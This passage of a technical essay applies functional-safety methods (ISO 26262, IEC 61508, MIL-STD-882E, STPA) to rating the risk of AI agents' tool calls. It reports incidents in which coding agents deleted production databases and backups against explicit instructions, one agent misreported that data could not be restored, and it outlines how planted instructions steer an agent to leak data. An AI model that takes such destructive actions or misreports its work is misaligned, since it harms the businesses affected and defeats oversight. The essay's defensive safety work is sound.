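A label can also become inaccurate when the server's software changes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes a failure called *schema-epoch drift*. The model forms a call based on one version's description of a tool, but a different version executes it, with a different effect. The call is still valid, so the host has no error to detect.

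Their main example is `create_repository`, a tool on GitHub's MCP server that creates a repository for a project's files. Up to version 1.3, leaving out the optional `private` argument produced a public repository, and GitHub's record of the change shows that the argument's old description did not mention this. GitHub made private the default in version 1.4, published on 17 June 2026, to reduce the risk that agents would create public repositories unintentionally (GitHub, 2026).

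The new default is safer, but it creates a problem where both versions are in use. A model given the 1.4 description can reasonably omit the argument when the user wants a private repository. If a server running 1.3 receives that call, it creates a public repository, and anything the agent later uploads there is public too. Kim and Kang confirmed the reversal by running GitHub's unmodified code against a local recorder, which avoided creating real repositories. A static label does not distinguish the two outcomes. PolicyLayer gives *create_repository* in version 1.3.0 a single label, medium-risk write, which fairly describes creating a repository but applies whether the repository is public or private.

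Kim and Kang found similar reversals in three other products. Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, Redis is a data store, Git is the version-control program that GitHub is built on, and DBHub is a server that connects agents to databases.

| Call | Effect in the older version | Effect in the newer version | Did the tool's description change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: create a repository, privacy not specified | Public | Private | Yes |
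| Azure: create a Redis store, network access not specified | Public network access on | Public network access off | Yes |
| Git reference server: compare file versions, with one particular argument | Writes a file | Rejects the call | No |
| DBHub: send a certain command in read-only mode | Changes the database | Rejects the call | No |

The newer version is safer in all four cases. The danger arises when an operator rolls back to the older version, or during a gradual upgrade when some copies of the server are still old. A risk rating made after the upgrade will be too low for the older version. Comparing descriptions would reveal the GitHub and Azure changes but not the other two. DBHub's "read-only" label was false for version 0.22.2 and had become true by version 0.22.6, but the text that the model sees stayed the same.

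An approval prompt may not help, because the tool can change while the call is waiting for approval. Kim and Kang tested this with an artificial tool and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Under the tool's first description, a missing recipient meant a safe default. While the call waited, the server switched to a version with a different default and notified the host that its tools had changed. Codex kept the original arguments, and all 12 held calls had the new effect. Six control calls, in which the tool stayed the same or changed compatibly, had the expected effect, and two calls under stricter settings stopped without any effect. The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a real product, but because the tool was artificial, it does not show how often. In a separate test with GitHub's real server, they rolled the server back from 1.4 to 1.3 while calls were waiting, and every waiting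 call produced a request for a public repository.

The remedy they propose is *formation-consistent dispatch*, which ties each call to the version whose description the model read:

1. When the model forms a call, the host stores the description that the model saw, together with the identity of the software and configuration behind it.
2. When the time comes to run the call, a gateway sends it to that exact version if the version is still in service.
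3. If the operator has retired the version, the gateway may use one replacement. The host must have recorded that replacement when the model formed the call, along with evidence that this particular call is safe there.
4. In every other case the gateway refuses, and the agent has to form a new call and obtain any approval again.

The evidence in step 3 is a chain of inclusions: actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects. A program predicts the effects from the replacement's source code and checks that they fall within what the original call was allowed to do. The first inclusion, that the prediction covers everything the code can do, is an assumption that depends on a person having reviewed the rules for that tool.

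To test the scheme, Kim and Kang formed six calls under GitHub version 1.4, then retired that version and left 1.3 as the replacement. Three calls specified a private repository and three omitted the argument. Accepting only the exact version blocked all six calls, including the three explicit ones, which were harmless. Accepting any replacement let all six run, and the three without the argument requested public repositories. Formation-consistent dispatch ran the three explicit calls and blocked the other three.

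The scheme requires a good deal of work from its operator. The researchers' rules for four tools handled 29 of 32 software releases without changes. The other three, all releases of DBHub, would have needed human review because the developers had moved the relevant code. The operator must also list every setting that could change what a call does, and the system cannot detect drift caused by an unlisted setting. With 32 requests running at once, the protected system completed 62.7% as many requests per second as an unprotected one.

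A simpler precaution for the GitHub and Azure cases is to specify the argument every time. In Kim and Kang's tests, an explicit `private: true` created a private repository under both GitHub versions. But this works only if somebody knows which argument matters, and it would not have helped with DBHub, where the call was identical and only the server's response had changed. A company that fixes each tool's version in a registry, as AWS recommends, could also check the tool's label after a rollback.

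### Other tools in the session

A tool's risk can change when another tool joins the session, even if the first tool, its version and its target stay the same. Model Context Protocol's post on risk labels discusses the programmer Simon Willison's argument about a "lethal trifecta" of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Language models follow instructions in the text they read and can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page, an e-mail or a calendar entry. To steal data this way, an attacker needs the agent to have all three capabilities, because the planted instructions arrive in untrusted content and direct the agent to send private data out.

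The customer-service agent has all three if it also reads messages from customers. Its search tool is read-only and its e-mail tool destroys nothing, so an honest author could give both reassuring hints. If the company removes the e-mail tool, and the agent has no other way to send data out, searching the files becomes much less risky, although the search tool's label stays the same. A read-only search tool therefore has no fixed risk. Researchers have demonstrated an attack that combined a calendar server, a malicious event description and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The code tool was the most important part of the chain and would have been equally dangerous if built into the host. MCP contributes to the risk by making it easy for users to combine tools from servers whose authors know nothing about each other.

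The argument is about how the theft works, not how often it happens, and it is hard to turn into a rule. An office assistant needs private files, incoming messages and outgoing mail to do its job, so a ban on combining the three would rule out many useful agents. A reader of Willison's newsletter, whose comment Model Context Protocol quotes, suggested a narrower rule. Each tool would be labelled with whether it reads private data, whether it brings in untrusted content, and whether it can send data out. Once untrusted content had entered the session, the host would either block any action that could leak data or require a person to approve it. The risk level would then depend on what had already happened in the session, while each tool's labels stayed fixed.

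The existing four hints do not support such a rule. A host can use openWorldHint to identify tools that contact outside systems, but no hint identifies private data. As of March 2026, a proposal from GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft. Even if the protocol adopts it, the server's author will have trouble filling in the labels, because whether a file-search tool reads private data depends on which folder the customer connects. The group that reviews annotations plans to discuss whether hosts should evaluate some of them during a session instead of relying on a fixed declaration, and whether a tool's results should also carry labels. Labelling results would help because the server could mark a salary file as sensitive without marking harmless files in the same folder.

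The three capabilities cover only data theft, so a session without them can still be unsafe in other ways. An attacker who wants to destroy records needs only untrusted content and a deletion tool. An agent can also do serious damage with no attacker involved.

### Live data and broad permissions

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera is a security company that sells protection against such damage, and its collection cannot show how often agents fail because harmless deletions go unreported. The cases are more useful as evidence of how agents fail, and the most widely reported ones involve coding agents deleting live data.

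**Replit, July 2025.** Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the AI agent of the programming platform Replit. The agent reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry. It also had an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025). The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it by hand (Fortune, 2025).

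Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". The agent was restricted only by written instructions, which it could break because it still had the necessary access. Tom's Hardware reported that Replit then began to separate development databases from production ones automatically. The company also improved its system for restoring data and added a planning-only mode. The deletion would have been routine on a development copy, but it reached live data because the platform did not keep the two apart. Mislabelling was not the main cause, since a "destructive" label on the tool would have been equally correct for both.

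**PocketOS, April 2026.** PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in a single call. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it found a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026).

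PocketOS had a rule that classified the action correctly. Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them. But the rule depended on the model following it, and the model didn't. The other failures were outside the model. Railway's interface let one call wipe a volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and access tokens had permissions broad enough to cross from staging into production. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane put more weight on these weaknesses than on the model's decision.

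The closest thing to a misclassification concerned the token. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the owners had not realised the token the agent found would allow this kind of access. In effect, they had rated a credential too low, and no label on a tool would have corrected that. The Verge also advises caution about the details because some come from the chatbot's own account, and a model's explanation of its actions is weak evidence of their cause. The outcome is better established. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway, the hosting company, restored the data and broadened a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours. The harm was reversible only because Railway could still recover what its own interface had deleted.

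In July 2026, the Russian site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), treats the case as a lesson in the danger of unrestricted permissions. The model misclassified the target of its action, and because its rights were unrestricted, nothing outside the model could correct the error.

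The other case shows that the problem is not confined to databases. An agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an upcoming season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The season was weeks from release, and somebody had given the agent access to the production server (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). That access is the clearest known cause. We would need more detail about the agent's settings to judge whether a label played any part.

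A stricter label on the deletion tool would probably have changed little in the Replit and PocketOS cases, where the people in charge already considered the action dangerous and had told the agent so. A label can stop a call only if the host acts on it, and many hosts do not. Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 popular open-source hosts and toolkits for building agents and found that 32 have no approval step for an ordinary MCP call by default. In 39 of the 41, marking a tool as destructive had no effect.

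An enforced approval step might have prevented some of the damage at PocketOS, since a person could have refused a request to delete a storage volume during a routine staging task. But the prompt would have had to show that the volume held live data and its backups. Without that information, the request might have looked like part of the staging work, because the owners did not know that the agent's token also worked outside staging.

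## How safety standards set an integrity level

Deleting a storage volume was routine in PocketOS's staging environment and a disaster in production, and a label on the deletion tool has to cover both cases. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 avoid this problem by rating events instead of components. In a *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA), they rate each combination of a malfunction and a driving situation separately, and the worst result determines how dependable the protection must be. IEC 61508 and the US military's safety standard use other methods, which differ mainly in whether the rater needs to know how often the system errs.

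### A steering system, step by step

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has published a HARA of a generic steer-by-wire system, in which electronics carry the driver's commands to the wheels. The analysis runs as follows:

1. The analysts define what the system does. They listed 24 functions, such as sensing how hard the driver turns the steering wheel.
2. They work out how each function could go wrong and what the car would then do. They found 138 malfunctions, 84 of which could lead to a hazard, and settled on six hazards for the vehicle as a whole. In one of them, the car moves sideways further than the driver commanded, or in the opposite direction.
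3. They combine the hazards with driving situations. NHTSA used 14, which differ in speed, type of road and whether pedestrians are present.
4. They rate each resulting hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability.
5. They look up the ASIL for each set of ratings. A hazard takes the highest ASIL it receives in any situation.
6. They write a safety goal for the hazard, and the goal carries the ASIL.

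A static label leaves out step 3. In Kugler Maag's example, headlights going out unintentionally becomes a hazardous event when the car is on a winding country road in the dark.

The classes for step 4 are:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable: at least 99% of drivers avoid the harm |
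| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low: under 1% of operating time | Normally controllable: 90% to 99% avoid it |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium: 1% to 10% of operating time | Difficult to control or uncontrollable: fewer than 90% avoid it |
| 4 | – | High: over 10% of operating time | – |

The standard rates severity by injury. One way it does this is with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (usually fatal). An event is S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury of grade 5 or 6, and S2 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing one of grade 3 or above. S0 includes damage unrelated to safety, and an event rated 0 on any of the three scales needs no ASIL. On a literal reading, an emptied customer database would be S0, so anyone who adapts the standard to an agent's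 tools needs a different severity scale.

The time shares for exposure come from an annex to ISO 26262. They suit situations that last a while, such as driving on a motorway. For brief situations, exposure is rated by how often they occur, from less than once a year for most drivers (E1) to almost every drive (E4).

The percentages for controllability appear in an anonymous set of engineering notes, *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*. The notes recommend using driver studies and accident data as evidence, and choosing C3 when unsure between C2 and C3. The percentages refer to average drivers, and Kugler Maag points out that a team has to define the average driver before it can assess what that driver can do.

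The three ratings lead to one cell of this table:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

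QM stands for quality management and means that ordinary good practice is enough. If no class is 0, adding the three class numbers is a shortcut to the level. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D, and anything lower gives QM.

In NHTSA's example, a car traveling at 100 to 130 km/h on a country road steers itself into a head-on collision with another vehicle. The collision could kill people (S3), cars spend more than 10% of their driving time in such conditions (E4), and the driver can hardly prevent the crash (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D. The safety goal is to "prevent unintended self-steering in any direction under all vehicle operating conditions". It doesn't mention sensors, motors or programs because the engineers have not yet decided how to achieve it. JTEKT, which makes steering systems, also assigns ASIL D to electric power steering,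 with all three ratings at their maximum.

Other hazards of the same steer-by-wire system have lower ratings. Misleading feedback through the steering wheel is rated ASIL B, and drag from badly positioned rear wheels is rated ASIL A. Because the ratings differ by hazard, "an ASIL D steering system" is as imprecise as "a SIL 3 tool".

The shortcut works because the exposure and controllability classes are roughly tenfold steps, so adding the class numbers is much like multiplying the probabilities. The exposure thresholds are 1% and 10% of driving time, and the controllability thresholds are 1% and 10% of drivers failing to avoid the harm. The severity classes have no such numerical basis, so equating the step from "survival probable" to "survival uncertain" with a tenfold change in exposure, as the table does, is a value judgement.

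The table is also fairly lenient. Half of its 36 combinations give QM, including an event that could kill someone (S3) if the situation is very rare (E1) and most drivers could cope (C2). *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012), a set of slides for an industry meeting, recommended considering severity alone, partly because estimates of exposure can be subjective. A level based on severity alone would be harder to argue down, but every potentially fatal malfunction would then get the same level, whether the situation that makes it dangerous arises on every drive or once in ten years. A later section covers how far raters disagree in practice.

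### What analysts leave out of the rating

None of the three ratings is an estimate of how often the steering will fail. The exposure in the example would still be E4 even if the steering failed once in a million years.

Once a level is assigned, it sets a required failure rate. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, gives approximate targets of one failure in 100 million hours for ASIL D, one in 10 million for B and C, and one in a million for A. Lohn concedes that treating the levels only as failure rates oversimplifies the standards, since a level also determines how rigorously engineers must design and check the system.

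One reason to leave the failure rate out of the rating is that there is usually no design to measure at this stage. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues applied the same method to two kinds of steering and estimated no failure probabilities, because they were not working from a specific design. Guessing the rate would also distort the rating, because a team that expected its system to be reliable would assign it a lower level and then face weaker reliability requirements.

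Software may have no failure rate to estimate. Van Eikema Hommes, who reviewed a 2009 draft of ISO 26262, counts the separation of risk level from failure rate among the draft's strengths and argues that software fails differently from hardware. Software contains design errors and repeats them whenever the right conditions occur. This separation is probably the ISO method's most useful feature for someone rating an agent's tools, because they can assign a risk level without knowing how often the model errs.

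The rating also excludes planned safeguards. NHTSA's list of 24 functions includes two that reduce the effects of faults and warn the driver about them, but the analysts left both out of the hazard analysis because they are part of the design that addresses the hazards. If the analysts had assumed that a backup controller would take over after any fault, the driver would hardly notice the fault, so controllability would improve from C3 to C1 and the level would fall from ASIL D to ASIL B. The backup controller would then need to meet only ASIL B, even though it is the only thing that keeps the car out of the oncoming lane. For the same reason, an approval prompt that a team plans to build can't lower the rating of the deletion it is supposed to stop.

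The rule allows some outside help. ISO's definition of controllability includes "support from external measures", meaning measures outside the system under analysis. To count one, a team needs good grounds to believe that it will still work when the system fails.

### IEC 61508: the gap between actual and tolerable risk

IEC 61508 allows several ways to determine a SIL. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) describes a common qualitative method, the *risk graph*, which has four parameters. Three of them have close counterparts in ISO 26262.

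| Risk graph parameter | What the analyst estimates | Counterpart in ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence (C) | How bad the harm would be | Severity |
| Exposure (F) | How often, and for how long, people are in danger | Exposure |
| Avoidance (P) | How likely people are to fail to avoid the harm | Controllability |
| Demand rate (W) | How often the unwanted event would occur | None |

The analyst starts with the consequence and follows the branches of a chart. A typical chart has four classes of consequence, two of exposure, two of avoidance and three of demand rate. Each step down in the demand rate lowers the result by one level. The results run from "no special requirement" through SIL 1 to SIL 4, and a further result beyond SIL 4 means that a single safety system is not enough.

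The risk graph requires a demand rate, which an ISO rating doesn't, and this makes it harder to use for an agent. The analyst has to estimate how often the dangerous event would happen without the safeguard, and for a deletion tool that includes how often the model would request the wrong deletion.

Quantitative methods make the logic clearer. In *layers of protection analysis*, the analyst multiplies the frequency of whatever starts the trouble by the probability that each existing protection fails:

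frequency of hazardous event = frequency of initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × …

If a chemical tank overfills once in 10 years and its relief valve fails one time in 10, the hazardous event happens about once in 100 years. If the company can tolerate it only once in 50,000 years, a new safety function must make it 500 times rarer, so the function may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. This factor of 500 is the *risk reduction factor*, which is the inverse of the probability of failure on demand (1 ÷ 0.002 = 500). It falls in the SIL 2 band.

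| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

This calculation counts the relief valve but not the new function whose level the analyst is trying to find, which is consistent with the rule about planned safeguards. The valve already exists and works independently of that function.

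The standard has two failure scales because some safeguards act rarely and others act all the time. The per-demand scale is for safeguards that have to act no more than about once a year, and the hourly scale is for the rest. A safeguard that fails one time in 1,000 will let something through once in 10,000 years if it has to act once a decade, but about every six weeks if it has to act every hour. A host that checks an agent's tool calls all day is much closer to the second case.

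As with ASILs, a higher SIL brings stricter requirements as well as a lower failure target. Jahanian notes that it typically requires better hardware and more rigorous engineering, operation and maintenance. Overestimating the risk therefore costs money, while underestimating it leaves people without enough protection.

### MIL-STD-882E: control in place of probability

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, rates most hazards by severity and probability. For software, the assessor replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware because, according to the standard, the chance that a given piece of software will fail is hard to determine and can't be estimated from past data. According to Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, no other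 system safety standard makes this substitution.

There are five *software control categories*, and a lower number means more autonomy. The assessor combines the category with the severity of the possible accident to find a *software criticality index*, from 1 (most critical) to 5:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nobody and nothing can reliably detect the problem and intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
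| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: somebody or something else must complete the command, and several independent mechanisms cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

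Software can have a high category without giving any commands. Software that displays information belongs in category 2 if an operator must act on that information immediately to prevent an accident.

The severity columns cover financial loss and environmental damage as well as injury. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, critical from $1 million, marginal from $100,000 and negligible below that. The dollar thresholds make the military scale easier to apply to business data than the ISO scale, since the destruction of a database worth $2 million would be critical even if nobody was hurt.

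The index determines how much work the developers must do. At index 1, they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. They can skip the code analysis at index 2, and the design analysis as well at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing. If the developers leave out required work, the program must record the software's contribution to risk as "high" at index 1, "serious" at index 2, "medium" at index 3 and "low" at index 4. The program manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting that level of risk.

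The Department of Defense stresses that this matrix is not an assessment of risk. A well-written program and a carelessly written one get the same index if they have the same authority and could cause the same accident. This is a sensible starting point when nobody can measure the software's error rate, and someone assessing an AI agent is in a similar position. The categories describe control over hardware, so they need some adaptation to cover records or payments.

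The matrix gives credit only for safeguards outside the software being graded. This is consistent with the ISO rule because the software does not lower its own requirements. For example, moving from category 2 to category 3 lowers the requirements because independent mechanisms now cover each hazard. But if an accident could be catastrophic, software in categories 1 and 2 gets the same index, so the chance for something else to step in doesn't reduce the required work.

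The categories and matrix here come from the 2012 text. The current issue is Change 1, which one standards catalogue lists as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

### Splitting a level between independent parts

A single component that meets ASIL D can be very expensive or impossible to build. ISO 26262 therefore allows *decomposition*, in which two elements share a requirement and either can achieve the safety goal alone. In Lohn's examples, two ASIL B elements can together satisfy ASIL D, and an ASIL A element and an ASIL B element can satisfy ASIL C. If levels A to D are numbered 1 to 4, the two elements' levels add up to the required level. In a steering system, the elements might be two controllers, each of which receives the driver's commands and can steer the car alone.

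The elements must be independent. If each of two safeguards fails one time in 1,000 and the failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in a million. But if they share a power supply that fails one time in 10,000, the pair will fail at least that often, however good the two safeguards are. That is about a hundred times the calculated rate.

Independence is harder with software because two copies of a program contain the same errors. Running the copies on separate computers protects against a hardware fault, but an input that triggers an error in one copy will trigger it in the other. Two language models that check each other's tool calls could similarly fail together if both read the same malicious web page.

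The product formula in layers of protection analysis also assumes that the protections are independent. When they depend on each other, Jahanian recommends methods such as fault tree analysis, in which the analyst maps how combinations of failures lead to the accident. Van Eikema Hommes warns that fault trees often assume independence too, so someone still has to check whether the protections share a power supply, data source or administrator account.

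### AI components

Lohn's paper was an early attempt to compare these levels with the performance of AI. In 2020, the best image classifiers still failed on more than one image in 100, even when allowed five guesses per image. That error rate is comparable to SIL 1 on the per-demand scale but far too high for the hourly scale. To meet civil aviation's least demanding target of one failure in 1,000 hours, a system that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997%. Lohn concluded that AI had a problem with reliability as well as testing.

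The comparison is now out of date as a measure of AI. It was also harsh at the time, because most wrong labels on photographs are not dangerous failures, and because a level applies to a whole safety function, which can be more reliable than its parts, as Lohn points out. The conversion from an hourly target to an error rate per call still holds. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls an hour, its error rate per call has to be 1,000 times lower than the hourly target.

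Established functional safety standards have little to offer on AI. ISO and IEC acknowledged this in a technical report, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged. According to the report, the mature standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The report sorts AI components in two ways. The first is by *usage level*, which describes how close the AI is to the safety function:

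| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the running safety system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the running safety system, but unable to decide, as in some diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can decide automatically |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
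| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

The second is by *technology class*. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, to cover what those standards lack. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. One AI system can contain several classes. The ordinary program code that runs a neural network can be class I, while deep learning models are, according to the report, more likely to be class II or III.

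These distinctions suggest what role a large language model should have in an agent. A model that decides whether a dangerous tool call may go ahead is in the position of level A1, and if it is also class III, there is no accepted way to show that it is dependable enough. If ordinary code makes that decision and the model cannot influence it, the model is at level D, where existing methods apply whatever the model's class. The report gives a sandbox as an example of such separation.

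The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and an agent's mistakes have this effect on the host's checks. A company claiming level D instead would have to show that its safeguard can cope with any number of bad requests. That seems feasible for a permission limit, which works the same way however many requests it receives, but much less plausible for a person who has to approve each one.

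The report also reprints the definition of harm from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which includes damage to property and the environment. This definition is broader than the one in IEC's 2004 guide and could more easily cover lost data, if data counts as property.

ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, concerns hazards caused by malfunctions. In a comparison of six standards, the US Department of Transportation observed that this focus may miss accidents in which systems interact dangerously even though each works as designed. Similarly, a language model that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong records may have no fault that an engineer could find and repair. MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard more broadly, as any condition that could lead to an accident.

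Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain how newer documents fill this gap for vehicles. ISO 21448 covers risks from functions that work as designed but are inadequate, such as a camera system that cannot cope with low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI components, and helps developers argue that these components are safe enough. Salako and Muhammad still use the second edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, as the baseline for functional safety in production vehicles.

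For other industries, ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope includes AI inside safety functions and the effect of security threats on safety, which IEC 61508 largely leaves out. The scope also covers conventional safety functions that keep a system with AI in it safe. A host that uses ordinary code to block an agent's deletions is an example.

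## Finding the ways a tool call can cause harm

NHTSA's analysts listed 138 malfunctions of a steering system before they rated any of them. Labeling a tool "high risk" without making such a list leaves no record of which harm the label refers to. The list is harder to draw up for an AI agent, because an agent can cause harm even when every tool works as its author intended. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method used in aviation and other high-risk industries, covers these cases because it looks for actions that are harmful in a particular situation, whether or not anything has broken.

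The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a *loss* as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system. This includes leaked data and a damaged reputation, so STPA suits business data better than ISO 26262's injury scale does. A *hazard* in STPA is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as live customer records being gone with no way to restore them. STPA's closest equivalent to a hazardous event is an *unsafe control action*, which is an action that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The handbook's example is an aircraft's brake command, which is necessary on landing but dangerous during take-off. Whether a brake command or a deletion tool call is unsafe depends on the context, since engineers would not have included either one if it were always unsafe.

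### A calendar agent that leaks a medical appointment

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent can read the calendar with `list_events`, change an entry with `update_event` and send a message with `send_email`. A user adds an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 PM, and the user agrees. The agent then e-mails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment.

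There was no attacker, and accurate labels on all three tools would not have revealed the problem. The user had even approved something, but it was the new time and not the wording of the e-mail. The analysis that Doshi and colleagues propose would find the leak in advance:

1. List the stakeholders. The user is a direct stakeholder, and the other people at the meeting are indirect ones.
2. Work out what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the attendees value prompt news of changes.
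3. Turn each value into a loss, here a leak of private information and a late notice.
4. Find the behaviours that could cause each loss, such as putting private details in an e-mail.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to address, and write requirements. Notifications must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell attendees about every change.
6. Turn the requirements into rules that a program can enforce.

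The privacy requirement becomes a rule that no e-mail may contain data that must be kept private from its recipient. All details of an event are private from people who are not attending it, and anything derived from private data is at least as private. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so the agent may not e-mail him anything about it. This rule applies whether or not anyone recognises that the appointment is sensitive, whereas a language model screening outgoing mail would have to infer that from the title. The other requirement becomes a rule that the agent must send one e-mail to every attendee directly after each update.

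A program outside the agent enforces the rules by blocking a step, requiring one, allowing one without asking, or asking the user to confirm. Everything the model reads can influence what it writes next, so an e-mail could leak details of unrelated events. The strictest policy that Doshi and colleagues consider blocks `send_email` once the agent has called `list_events`. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, so this policy would also stop the notices that the rule about order requires. A looser option hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the e-mail. They also suggest a preapproved template for developers willing to accept some risk, although a template with room only for the meeting's title and new time could leak little.

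The rules also need information that MCP servers don't reliably supply. Doshi and colleagues would require each server to declare what its tools can do, whether data is confidential and whether a tool's output is trustworthy. They expect that a company could trust such labels on its own tools, but not on tools from an open market.

To test the idea, they described the agent in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in formal logic. Alloy's analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set length and looks for one that breaks a rule. It quickly found private data leaking into an e-mail when the policies were left out. It found no violation once they were added, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent with each other and with useful work. The check does not cover longer sequences, real tools or wrong labels,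 and the program that would intercept real calls is still a plan. A model checker also cannot find a loss that nobody listed, so Alloy would have missed the e-mail leak if the analysts had left out privacy.

Doshi and colleagues limit the method to agents with a specific task because precise requirements are hard to write for an agent that might do anything. Similarly, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that the most advanced AI systems are safe, finds it unclear which hazardous events developers should identify.

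### Four ways to misuse a deletion tool

STPA gives analysts four prompts for each action. The table applies them to the customer-service agent's deletion tool.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not take it | A customer has asked the company to erase her data, and the agent leaves one of her records in place |
| The agent takes it | The filter also matches customers who only share a name |
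| The timing or order is wrong | The agent deletes a duplicate before copying its notes to the record that remains |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A bulk clean-up stops halfway and leaves invoices that belong to no customer |

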